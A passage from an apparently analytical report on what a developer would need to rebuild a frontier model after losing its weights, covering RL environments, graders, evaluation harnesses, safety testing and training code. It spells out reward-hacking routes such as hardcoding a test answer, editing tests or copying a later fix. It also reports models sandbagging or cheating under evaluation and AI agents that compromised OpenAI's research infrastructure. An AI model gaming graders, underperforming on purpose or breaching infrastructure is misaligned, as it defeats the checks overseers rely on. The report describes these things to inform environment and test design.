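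| Container | Operating system, Python and the libraries the program needs | Web server, database and browser |
| Tools | Command line and file editor | Clicking, typing and reading the page |
| Starting state | A booking program just before its programmers fixed a bug | 500 made-up flats with prices and free dates |
| Task prompt | "Stays that cross the end of a month show the wrong number of nights. Fix this." | "Find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in Lisbon from 3 to 7 May." |
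| Grader | A set of tests | A comparison with the known answer |

A container is a package that holds a program and everything the program needs to run the same way on any machine. For each attempt, the training program starts a fresh copy of the container, gives the model the prompt and carries out the commands that the model writes. When the model stops, the grader for the booking program runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the repair and must now pass. Tests in the second group already passed and must still pass, so a model gets no credit for correcting the number of nights in a way that breaks the prices. The attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

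One cloned website can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one because it is easy to set up the repository again at another point in its history.

The grader for a market analysis or an advertisement is usually a language model with a rubric. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a writer who joined a rubric project at the labelling company Mercor. Several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

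### Why graders need so much debugging

Suppose the only failing test in the booking program checks that a stay from 30 January to 2 February lasts three nights. The model could add a line that returns 3 for those two dates and leave the bug in place. If the container allows it, the model could also edit the test, or copy the real fix from the repository's record of later changes. Each of these would score 1. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task.

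Training then makes the problem worse. If 2% of attempts repair the bug and 1% cheat, a third of the attempts that training reinforces are cheats. The model will also learn a trick that works on many tasks faster than a repair that works on only one.

Faults can occur in any part of the environment. The container may include a leftover file with the answer, or a search tool may lead to the published fix. A bug in the cloned website may hide the cheapest flat, which makes the task impossible. The prompt may omit something the tests require. A grader that checks only whether the right flat has a booking will reward a model that books every flat on the site.

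For the booking program, the builder can keep the tests out of reach until the model has finished, delete the later history and test more dates. But each repair can cause a new fault. For example, cutting off the internet prevents the model from looking up the fix, but may also stop the program from downloading a library. The builder therefore has a strong model attempt the task again, reads the attempts that scored well, and repeats the process until none of the high scores comes from cheating. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations".

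Graders can also reject good work. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding tasks. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that a check of 138 of the tasks found substantial problems in 59.4% of them, even though people had already vetted the set once. The checked tasks may have been worse than the rest.

A developer that loses an environment also loses all this debugging. Repeating the work requires a strong model, since a weak one may never find the loopholes that a frontier model would use. After a weight wipe, the developer would have to search with another organisation's model, and its own new model might still find more loopholes during training. An environment that survives keeps its repairs, but it may need a new grader if the old one was a model.

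### Prices and build times

Barber and Denain collected these prices, which vary widely with the field and the difficulty of the work:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Most tasks | $200–2,000 each |
| Rare, very complex software tasks | About $20,000 each |
| Simple website clone | About $20,000 |
| Detailed clone of a product such as Slack | Up to about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

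The price of a simple clone comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Kourabi and Patel's article, and the $300,000 figure comes from a single interviewee.

Prices give a rough upper limit on build times. If programmers cost $40 an hour and the whole price went to wages, a $20,000 clone would take 500 hours, or about three weeks for four people. A $300,000 clone would take 7,500 hours, or nearly five months for ten people. Different teams can build different sites at the same time, so a hundred simple clones needn't take much longer than one. Writing the tasks is often the larger job. Three hundred tasks at $200 each cost $60,000, three times the price of the simple clone they run on.

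Cheap tasks may cost developers more in the end. Mechanize, a start-up that sells software-engineering environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during RL training. If the grader is faulty, the developer wastes that money as well as the price of the task.

Prices for related data in late 2026 fall in a similar range. According to 虎嗅网, Chinese developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a real user's actions and about 10,000 yuan ($1,480) for a complete record of a complex piece of office work. These are recordings rather than environments, but a builder can turn them into tasks.

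Total spending is much less certain. The technology news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 a task, that would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, growing three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would come to only $450 million. Both sources could be right, because Wing VC counted only some kinds of vendor and The Information described a plan, but neither figure is from Anthropic's accounts.

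Newer figures cover all kinds of human-made data, so they show that the market is growing fast but not how much of the money goes on environments. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's report that Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, with about 91% from developers of general AI models. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds RL environments.

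### How long a million tasks would take

If people have to write the tasks again by hand, the time needed is

time = tasks × hours per task ÷ (people × hours per person per month).

If the developer needs one million tasks, each task takes ten hours, and 5,000 people each work 160 hours a month, the work takes 10,000,000 ÷ 800,000 = 12.5 months. If post-training can't begin until all the tasks are ready, a three-month pretraining run would be followed by a delay of 9.5 months. That is longer than any delay estimated so far for text, books or human comparisons, so each assumption is worth checking.

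Ten hours of work is plausible for a mid-priced task. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, and the writer in the 凤凰网 article answered an ad for work paying $45 an hour and up. If contractors receive two-thirds of a task's price and average $45 to $90 an hour, a $200 task covers 1.5 to 3 hours of work and a $2,000 task covers 15 to 30.

The industry could also supply the example's 5,000 full-time workers. About 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week, most of them presumably part-time. Two-thirds of its revenue in the first half of 2026 comes to about $68 million a month, which pays for 760,000 hours at $90 or 1.5 million at $45. Mercor alone already buys about as much labour as the example needs at the higher rate, or nearly twice as much at the lower one, though for many customers and many kinds of data. A developer with enough money could outbid some of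 those customers. With 10,000 people, the million tasks would take a little over six months.

Adding people doesn't help if nobody can check their work. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and called keeping up quality during growth "the number one bottleneck". A researcher said people who can oversee the work are hard to find. Supervisors have to make sure that contractors aren't just pasting in a chatbot's output and that each task works. Suppose each task also needs two hours from an experienced reviewer, and only 1,000 such reviewers exist. Reviewing then takes 2,000,000 hours ÷ 160,000 hours per month = 12.5 months as well, so doubling the number of writers would save no time.

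Rushing a data order risks getting bad data. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through several layers of subcontractors, until the people doing the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. They prepared the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest, so a buyer who checked only the first batch would have approved it. Chinese developers now test each vendor's data by training a model with and without it, and they blacklist vendors whose data doesn't help. After a weight wipe, a developer could run this test on a small model or a public one, but a task that helps a weak model may not improve a frontier model.

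Some vendors try to control quality by employing experts directly. According to the same article, Handshake AI employs about 800 experts full-time. At ten hours a task, they could write about 12,800 tasks a month, so a million tasks would take them more than six years.

The example's most doubtful assumption is that a rebuild needs a million tasks. No frontier developer has published its total, and the best public comparison is much smaller. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes training a model with about 85,000 task prompts for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out work in many steps. DeepSeek says the resulting model performs comparably to GPT-5. The example's 5,000 people could write 85,000 tasks in about five weeks. Frontier developers have almost certainly expanded their collections since then, but the example may still overstate what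 a rebuild needs.

### Copies that vendors and others keep

A developer may not have to rebuild the environments it bought. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell environments and say OpenAI has bought hundreds of website clones for about $20,000 each. A buyer pays once and reuses the clone for later models. A vendor that sells one environment to several developers has to keep a master copy, so it could deliver a replacement within days. Even if the developer had to pay again, 300 simple clones at that price would cost only $6 million.

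Exclusive environments are less certain to survive outside the developer. The vendor may have kept its files, but the contract may have required it to delete them. Most vendors also have fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers, so some may have closed by the time the developer asks for a copy. Relying on a single large vendor is also risky. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach there exposed 4 terabytes of data, and had not resumed it by July 2026.

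Governments could also stop a developer from buying lost environments again. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with US data companies. That includes some RL environments, though nobody gives a separate figure for them. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that Washington could stop these sales under existing law. If it did, a Chinese developer that lost its purchased environments might be unable to order them again, while an American competitor could still get the same files from the vendor.

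Environments that a developer builds itself usually have no outside copy. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers have recently brought substantially more of this work in-house, partly to avoid vendors' margins and partly to keep their training priorities secret. Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers acquire failed start-ups just to turn their private code into environments. If the buyer has the only copy of that code, nobody else can rebuild those tasks. Google has an advantage because it owns Sheets, Docs and Maps and could build new tasks on the real products instead of clones.

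The start-up Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, a collection of environments that anyone can download, in areas such as AI research and textbook questions. A developer could use these to test its training code immediately, although its competitors will have trained on them too.

A developer can store each of its own environments as a finished container or as the instructions for building one. The instructions take up a few kilobytes, but building from them usually requires downloading particular library versions from outside servers, and a task can stop working if one of those versions disappears. A million containers, at an assumed gigabyte each, would fill a petabyte, or far less if the developer stores shared files only once. A petabyte is only a tenth of the size of Common Crawl's archive, so the full containers are worth backing up.

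### Environments that AI builds

The SWE-rebench project uses a program to turn public code into tasks with little human work. As Kourabi and Patel describe it, the program starts with 450,000 pull requests from about 30,000 repositories. A pull request is a proposed change to a repository's code, often with a description of the problem and new tests. The program keeps pull requests that programmers accepted, that describe the problem well enough, and that add or change tests. A language model then reads each repository's files and writes installation instructions.

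Next, the program builds the container and runs the tests before and after applying the original programmer's repair. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the repair, all the failing tests pass after it, and the repair breaks nothing that worked. Of the 450,000 pull requests, 21,336 became tasks, or just under 5%.

If every pull request needed ten minutes in a container, 1,000 containers would finish the computation in about three days. Finding faults that the automatic checks miss would take longer, so two to six weeks is a reasonable guess for the whole job.

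A related project, SWE-smith, can make more tasks from the same code. It inserts bugs into a working program, for example by asking a model to add a subtle error or by swapping the branches of an if–else statement. It keeps a bug only if it makes at least one existing test fail. A developer could combine these tasks with ones from real pull requests, which are more realistic but fewer in number.

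DeepSeek built most of its V3.2 tasks in similar ways. Of the 85,000 prompts, 50,275 were search tasks, 5,908 involved writing code to solve a problem, and 24,667 were coding tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most of the remaining 4,000 or so used 1,827 environments that an AI agent generated. This is the strongest evidence against the 12.5-month estimate, because DeepSeek didn't need thousands of people to write these tasks one by one.

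DeepSeek went further nine months later. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no new post-training algorithm and says that all the substantive changes were in the data, including automated construction of environments. For coding tasks, AI agents carry out the same steps that take human builders many rounds. They build the environment, attempt the task, look for ways to cheat, fix the ones they find and adjust the difficulty.

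The finished model matches leading commercial models on several standard tests of agents but still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Automatic methods may work less well where only an expert can recognise a good answer, but the model's smaller size could also explain the gap. DeepSeek also improved its pretraining data and the model's design, so the gains can't all be attributed to the environments.

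Other teams have automated different parts of the work. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Scale-SWE, which divides the job among three agents that set up the container, write the tests and write the problem statement. In CLI-Gym, agents break a working command-line system to create faults for a model to repair. AgentScaler builds environments from 30,000 existing software interfaces.

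A weight wipe would destroy the developer's own environment-building agents, but the developer could start work on the first day of the rebuild with V4.1-Flash, whose weights DeepSeek has published.

AI models still build poor environments when nobody checks their work. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many people use AI to generate buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. Models have improved since then, but a model that builds environments may miss the same loopholes as the model being trained if they share blind spots. The supply of pull requests also limits automatic methods. At SWE-rebench's yield, half a million tasks would need more than 10 million pull requests, so the developer would have to use other programming languages and create tasks by inserting bugs.

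The next table repeats the calculation for different amounts of hand-written work, again with 5,000 people and ten hours per task. It assumes that the developer needs the whole set when pretraining ends.

| Case | Tasks to write by hand | Time | Delay after three months of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing bought back or generated | 1,000,000 | 12.5 months | 9.5 months |
| Half bought back or generated | 500,000 | 6.3 months | 3.3 months |
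| Four-fifths bought back or generated | 200,000 | 2.5 months | None |
| Set the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's, all by hand | 85,000 | 1.1 months | None |

The third case seems most realistic for a developer whose tasks are mostly code and common office software. A developer that relied on secret, expert-written tasks would be closer to the second case. Even then, RL training can start with the first few hundred thousand tasks while people write the rest, which would shorten the delay.

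### Matching tasks to the model's ability

A task can work perfectly and still teach the model nothing if it is too easy or too hard. DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows why. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the training program compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = score of this attempt − average score of the group.

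Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the average reward is 0.125, so the success gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

The share of attempts that succeed is the pass rate. If the pass rate is *p* and the model makes *n* attempts, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is

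1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model passes a task 2% of the time, its chance of at least one success is 15% in eight attempts and 73% in 64. This is why several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A pass rate of zero may mean that the task is impossible. But one interviewee described mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some tasks that look impossible become learnable as the model improves. Developers may drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

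A surviving set of tasks therefore suits the lost model as it was late in training. Suppose that model solved a task 30% of the time, but the rebuilt model, before any RL, solves it 0.1% of the time. About 94% of groups of 64 attempts would then contain no success. The rebuilt model first needs the easier tasks that the old one had outgrown. If the developer deleted those to save space, it has to make them again, though easy tasks are the simplest to generate automatically.

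Saved attempts can shorten this stage. Kourabi and Patel report that developers keep records of earlier attempts and reuse them in midtraining and other stages. A new model fine-tuned on the lost model's successful attempts would learn how to solve many tasks before RL begins. DeepSeek used a similar method within a single project. It trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained the final model on examples they generated. Models trained this way scored slightly below the specialists, and further RL closed the gap. A developer that had lost its saved attempts would need another model of similar strength to generate new ones.

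Sorting the tasks again takes some computing, and running the containers may take much longer than generating the text. A million tasks with 64 attempts each make 64 million attempts. If each attempt produces 20,000 tokens and 10,000 chips generate 1,000 tokens per second each, generating the text would take about a day and a half. Kourabi and Patel say that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, can run more than 10,000 containers at once. If each attempt occupies one of 10,000 containers for ten minutes, the full set would take about 44 days.

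A developer can avoid most of that wait by first running four attempts at each task, which takes under three days, and then testing only the doubtful ones further. It can't start until its new base model exists, so any time spent on this testing delays the rebuild. However, old records of pass rates at each stage of training would give it a good first guess, because roughly the same tasks should be hard for a model rebuilt from the same data. RL can begin with that guess, and the developer can correct it during training, since every training attempt also measures the pass rate. Re-sorting the tasks should add a few days to the rebuild with those records, and perhaps one or two weeks without them.

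## Evaluation harnesses and private test sets

Developers keep some tasks out of training and use them to measure what a model has learned. To run such a test, a developer needs the tasks, software that gives them to the model and scores its answers, and usually some results for comparison. These include earlier models' scores and human baselines, which record how well or how quickly people did the same tasks.

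| Part | Who else has a copy | Rough lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Open test software and public questions | Anyone | Hours |
| In-house additions to the software | Usually nobody | One to three weeks |
| Private questions | Usually nobody | Two to four months |
| Human baselines | Sometimes an outside tester | One to three months |
| The lost model's scores and answers | Outside testers and customers, in part | Impossible to recreate |

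The lead times of weeks or months are estimates. Evaluation software is easy to replace because good tools are free. Examples include Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI.

### Tests during training

Developers choose a data mixture by testing small trial models. In Hugging Face's trials for SmolLM3, training on a mixture with 25% code led to noticeably worse results on English tests, so the team cut the share of code to 10%.

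Tests can also reveal a failing run. After 1 trillion of SmolLM3's planned 11 trillion tokens, its average prediction error was still falling normally, but the model scored worse on tests than its smaller predecessor, SmolLM2, had at the same point. The team traced the problem to a bug that gave parts of the model on different chips the same random starting numbers, and restarted the run. They lost about three days of training, but would have lost a month if they had found the bug at the end. The prediction error alone gave them little reason to stop, and Hugging Face calls the stored scores of SmolLM2's checkpoints "critical" to the discovery.

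During reinforcement learning, tests help a developer decide when to stop, because a separate test that played no part in training can catch overoptimisation.

### Matching a model that no longer runs

At the end of a rebuild, the developer has to check whether the new model is as good as the old one. It can't run the old model, so it has to compare the new model's results with the old model's stored scores and answers. If it has lost those too, it can use published results, but these rarely cover its private tests.

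A record of each answer is much more useful than a total score. If two models are equally good, the gap between their scores will fall within this margin about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(*d* ÷ *n*).

Here *n* is the number of questions and *d* is the share that only one of the two models gets right. Suppose both models score about 80% on 500 questions. With only the old total, the developer has to assume that the models' mistakes are unrelated, so *d* is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 and the margin is 5 points. If the developer finds from the stored answers that *d* is 0.10, the margin shrinks to 2.8 points. Getting that precision from totals alone would take 1,600 questions.

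The comparison also fails if the developer has lost the old test settings. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested open Qwen3 models under different settings without changing their weights. The tests were GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects.

| What changed | Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
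|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum answer length, from 8 to 1,024 tokens | GSM8K | 0.08% | 93.18% |
| Rule for finding the final answer in the text | GSM8K | 54.59% | 90.37% |
| Prompt format and method of reading the chosen option | MMLU | 21.10% | 77.20% |
| Order of five worked examples in the prompt | MMLU | 35.8% | 69.8% |

With a limit of eight tokens, the model never had room to finish. In the second row, the answers were identical character for character, but the worst rule often picked a number from the middle of the working. The 21.10% came from a scorer that looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply, but the prompt format didn't reliably put it there.

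A developer would notice failures that large. Smaller differences are more dangerous because they look like real differences in ability. Two reasonable rules for finding the answer gave scores of 87.87% and 90.37%. A team that used one rule before the loss and the other after it might conclude that its rebuilt model was 2.5 points better or worse than the original.

A model can also depend on the exact prompt it trained with. *Augur* (2026), which tests models on product and policy decisions, describes a fine-tuned model that scored 0% on 11 cases with a generic prompt and 73% (eight correct) with the prompt from its training. The sample is small, but the generic prompt clearly caused the zero score, because with it the model recommended actions that weren't on the list of allowed answers.

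Even the program that runs a model can affect its score. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which the same model's GSM8K scores differed by up to 16.6 points across five such programs. But when METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, changed both its tasks and its testing infrastructure, the new infrastructure accounted for only a small share of the changes in scores. To measure the effect of infrastructure directly, a tester has to run the same model on the old and new systems, which is impossible if the model no longer exists.

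A developer can partly work around lost settings by testing a public model whose old score it still has. If the restored harness reproduces that score, the settings are probably close to the originals. But any remaining differences may affect the developer's own model differently. Verma found that changing how the chosen option is read moved the score by 56 points for a Qwen model, 12.6 for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model.

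Keeping the full text of the old model's answers is safer, because the developer can then score old and new answers by the same rule. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) rescored the stored answers of five models with a different rule and recovered accuracy that the original rule had hidden. Rescoring can't repair an answer that a length limit cut off, though, because the model never generated the rest.

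### Leaked and saturated public tests

Losing private tests does little harm to early decisions, because anyone can download hundreds of public ones. Hugging Face, for example, chose SmolLM3's data using public tests such as MMLU. But public tests are much less reliable for evaluating a finished frontier model, because the model may have seen the answers.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for such leaks in this public coding test. GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. Each could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the task never mentioned, and the model's reasoning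 included details about it from the software's release notes.

Leaked test questions could distort the comparison between the original and rebuilt models. If the new web crawl contained more copies of the test than the old one, the rebuilt model would score higher without being more capable. An equally capable model would score lower if the developer had become better at removing test questions from its corpus.

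Many public tests are also saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. OpenAI audited 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks and found flaws in 82 (59.4%). A model without leaked knowledge would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and by February 2026 the best reported score was already 80.9%.

Private tests saturate too. METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, but in its next progress report it called the new version "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly in public models and getting harder to measure.

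Saturation is a particular problem after a weight wipe. The old and new models could both score 98% on an easy test and still differ greatly on hard work. The developer can write a harder test but can't run the old model on it, so it needs the old model's scores on hard enough questions from before the loss.

### Replacing private questions and human baselines

Good test questions take many hours of expert work. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 existing problems and kept 500. Suppose a developer wants 500 new private problems and has to discard the same share of drafts. If each draft takes ten hours to write and three to review, the work would take about 22,100 hours, or 2.8 months for 50 specialists working 160 hours a month. The developer might discard fewer problems if they were written for the purpose, but OpenAI's later audit shows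 that three reviewers can miss serious flaws.

AI can't yet do much of this work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. AI agents can already build RL environments, but designing a test also means deciding what is worth measuring. A developer could hold back some of its new RL tasks as tests, but they would cover only skills it already trains.

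Rewriting lost questions from memory wouldn't restore the old comparison. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave models six wordings of each multiple-choice question. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on 15% to 30% of the questions.

Human baselines take still more work. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR used more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, totalling 2,529 hours. Even so, 21 of the 169 tasks had only researchers' estimates of how long a person would need. At $50 to $150 an hour, which METR has paid programmers in another project, those hours would cost $126,000 to $379,000. Fifty people working 20 hours a week could repeat the work in two and a half weeks.

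Human baselines take much longer to collect for harder tests. In METR's two collections of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. At that rate, getting three successes on each of 100 tasks would take about 600 attempts. If each attempt lasted 40 hours, 100 people working 30 hours a week would need eight weeks. The amount of work is probably one reason METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more in January 2026.

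Recruiting may also have become harder. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more programmers were declining to join a METR study because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the study's pay from $150 an hour to $50, which put some people off.

New participants may work faster or slower than the old ones, which would change a model's result even if the model were identical. METR's main measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that if all the human times were off in the same direction by as much as individuals typically differ, time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour result could become 23 hours or a little over four.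 To avoid a false difference, the developer has to recalculate the old model's result with the new human times, which requires a record of how the old model did on each task. METR used such records to correct an error in its analysis, and the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

A developer that used METR's tests might not have to collect baselines, because METR publishes its data. But *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, found that only a few benchmarks report human times.

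### Safety tests before release

A rebuilt model needs new safety tests, because results for the old weights don't prove that the new ones are safe. Developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Outside organisations do some of the evaluation with their own tests, which would survive if the developer lost its own. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. A developer that had lost its training logs might struggle to answer such questions.

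METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how long one evaluation takes. The team first tries the model on a small set of tasks to find the tools and instructions that bring out its full ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. The runs take a day in theory, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because systems break, tasks need repair and people have to check suspicious successes for cheating.

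A developer can run its other safety tests at the same time, so two to six weeks is a reasonable guess for all the testing, or longer if the model turns out to need more training. Every new model needs this testing, so the release schedule has to include that time even if no tests were lost. Losing the tests adds a delay only if the replacements aren't ready when the model is.

Suppose pretraining takes three months, post-training takes one, and writing new private safety tests takes four. The tests will be ready when the model is if the developer starts writing them on day one, but three months late if it waits until pretraining ends. During those three months, a developer in a race might be tempted to use the finished model internally, or even release it, without the tests.

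## Training code, run records and staff knowledge

Besides data, tasks and tests, a developer needs software that can run training on thousands of chips, a record of the settings that worked, and people who know how to use both. The software and settings take up little space. A custom training pipeline may need tens of thousands of lines of code, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the think tank RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026). At 50 bytes a line, even 100,000 lines fill 5 megabytes. But a developer that lost every copy would have to repeat much of the debugging and many of the experiments behind the code.

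### How the code trains one model on many chips

A frontier model is too big to train on one chip. The training program typically keeps three numbers for each weight (the weight itself and two running statistics), and each number takes four bytes. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion weights, therefore needs about 4.9 terabytes. The chips that trained it hold 80 gigabytes each, so these numbers alone fill more than 60 chips. Meta used 16,384 chips to finish training in a reasonable time.

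Training code usually divides the work in three ways at once. Tensor parallelism splits each large matrix among several chips, which multiply their own parts and exchange the results. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few of the model's layers and passes the data from one group to the next. Data parallelism makes many copies of the whole model and feeds each copy different text.

In data parallelism, each copy of the model calculates a gradient, which lists how much the prediction error would change if each weight rose slightly. The code averages the gradients and applies the same update to every copy. If four copies calculate 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 for one weight, all four must use the average, 0.25, or their weights would no longer match. Every chip therefore has to wait for the slowest one, and a single broken chip can stop thousands of others.

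Chips break often at this scale. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* counts 419 failures in the 54 days that Meta spent training Llama 3.1 405B, or one about every three hours. With 100,000 equally reliable chips, there would be one every 30 minutes. After a failure, the run returns to its last checkpoint, so the code has to decide how often to save. Epoch AI estimates the share of time lost as

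share lost = *c*/*t* + *g*λ*t*/2,

where *c* is the time needed to save a checkpoint, *t* is the time between checkpoints, *g* is the number of chips and λ is the rate at which one chip fails. Saving less often reduces the first term but increases the second, because each failure destroys half an interval's work on average. The loss is smallest when

*t* = √(2*c*/(*g*λ)).

For Meta's run, where saving took about 2.5 seconds, the best interval was about four minutes and the loss was about 2.1%.

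The formula leaves out the time it takes to restart. Epoch AI estimates that reloading the model took about five minutes. Preparing a new machine from scratch can take hours, so good training code keeps spare machines ready and swaps them in automatically. If Meta's engineers had needed an hour to handle each failure by hand, the run would have lost more than 17 days. With 100,000 chips, the next failure would usually occur before they had handled the last one.

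### A rare bug in GPT-4.5's training

OpenAI described the training of GPT-4.5 in a podcast in April 2025. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, which summarizes the podcast, says the project took about two years, including a year of preparation before the run. The software that had trained GPT-4 couldn't train GPT-4.5. According to quotations in *gpt 4.5*, a page of notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, no single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI had to spread the run across several and change how the code kept track of the model's state.

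The run started with known problems, and more appeared along the way. At one point, the team was investigating several bugs with different symptoms. One was a crash that happened only once in every hundred or thousand steps, which made it easy to dismiss as a hardware fault. The engineers voted on the most likely cause, and the fewest votes went to the actual one, a simple summing function in PyTorch, the free software library that most AI developers use.

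OpenAI does most of its calculations with programs it wrote for its chips, and uses PyTorch for unusual cases that have little effect on speed. One of those cases used a part of PyTorch's summing function that most people's programs never run. An engineer found the error by reading the code, and correcting one line fixed the whole set of bugs.

A team that lost the code would also lose many small repairs like this one. It could recover the PyTorch repair if OpenAI had shared it with the library's maintainers, but not repairs to OpenAI's private code. It would also lose the tools OpenAI built to tell a broken chip from corrupted data or a programming error. Without them, engineers might spend weeks replacing working chips when the fault was in the software.

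Mature code also runs faster. Early in the GPT-4.5 run, the team's status tracker showed an estimated training time of about two years. The estimate kept falling as engineers fixed problems, and Deciphr AI quotes one of them as saying that some changes made during the run helped more than expected. A developer that still had the final code could start a rebuild at the speed the original run reached only later. The hardware might also be more reliable the second time, because failure rates are highest when a new generation of chips is first installed.

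### What open frameworks supply

A developer that lost its code could download Nvidia's Megatron-LM, Microsoft's DeepSpeed or OLMo-core, the code used to train Olmo 3. These free frameworks can split a model across chips, average gradients, and save and reload checkpoints. An experienced team could use one to train a small model within days.

It is hard to know how well public training code would work at the frontier, because commercial developers don't publish their own systems for comparison. The account of GPT-4.5's training suggests that public code would fall short in training across several clusters, diagnosing faults and adapting the work to a particular network. It may also lack the fastest kind of checkpointing, which stores each chip's data in the memory of other chips. Only Google had demonstrated this method when Epoch AI wrote its analysis.

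Slower code may still be good enough to start with. Suppose the lost code used 40% of the chips' peak speed and finished pretraining in three months. An open framework that reaches 30% would take 3 × 40 ÷ 30 = 4 months. If the team needs two months to write code as fast as the original, it has these options:

| Choice | Pretraining finished | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the fast code | Month 5 | 2 months |
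| Use the open framework throughout | Month 4 | 1 month |
| Start with the open framework and switch after two months | Month 3.5 | Half a month |

In the last case, the run is half finished when the fast code arrives, and the rest takes a month and a half. OpenAI's changes during the GPT-4.5 run show that a team can improve its code partway through, though any switch may introduce new bugs. If the open framework kept crashing at full scale, the developer would have to wait for better code or begin with fewer chips.

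The code for reinforcement learning has three months of slack. It is also more varied, because it has to generate answers, run thousands of containers, collect scores and update the model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 20 July the company shut down one of these parts, the container service it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions.

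The computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Part of the pause was deliberate, to allow time for security work. But OpenAI still had all its code, staff and models, so a developer that had to rewrite such a service would probably need longer.

### What the run record adds

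Code can run training with almost any settings, and the run record contains the ones that worked. The learning rate is among the most important. In the simplest method,

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

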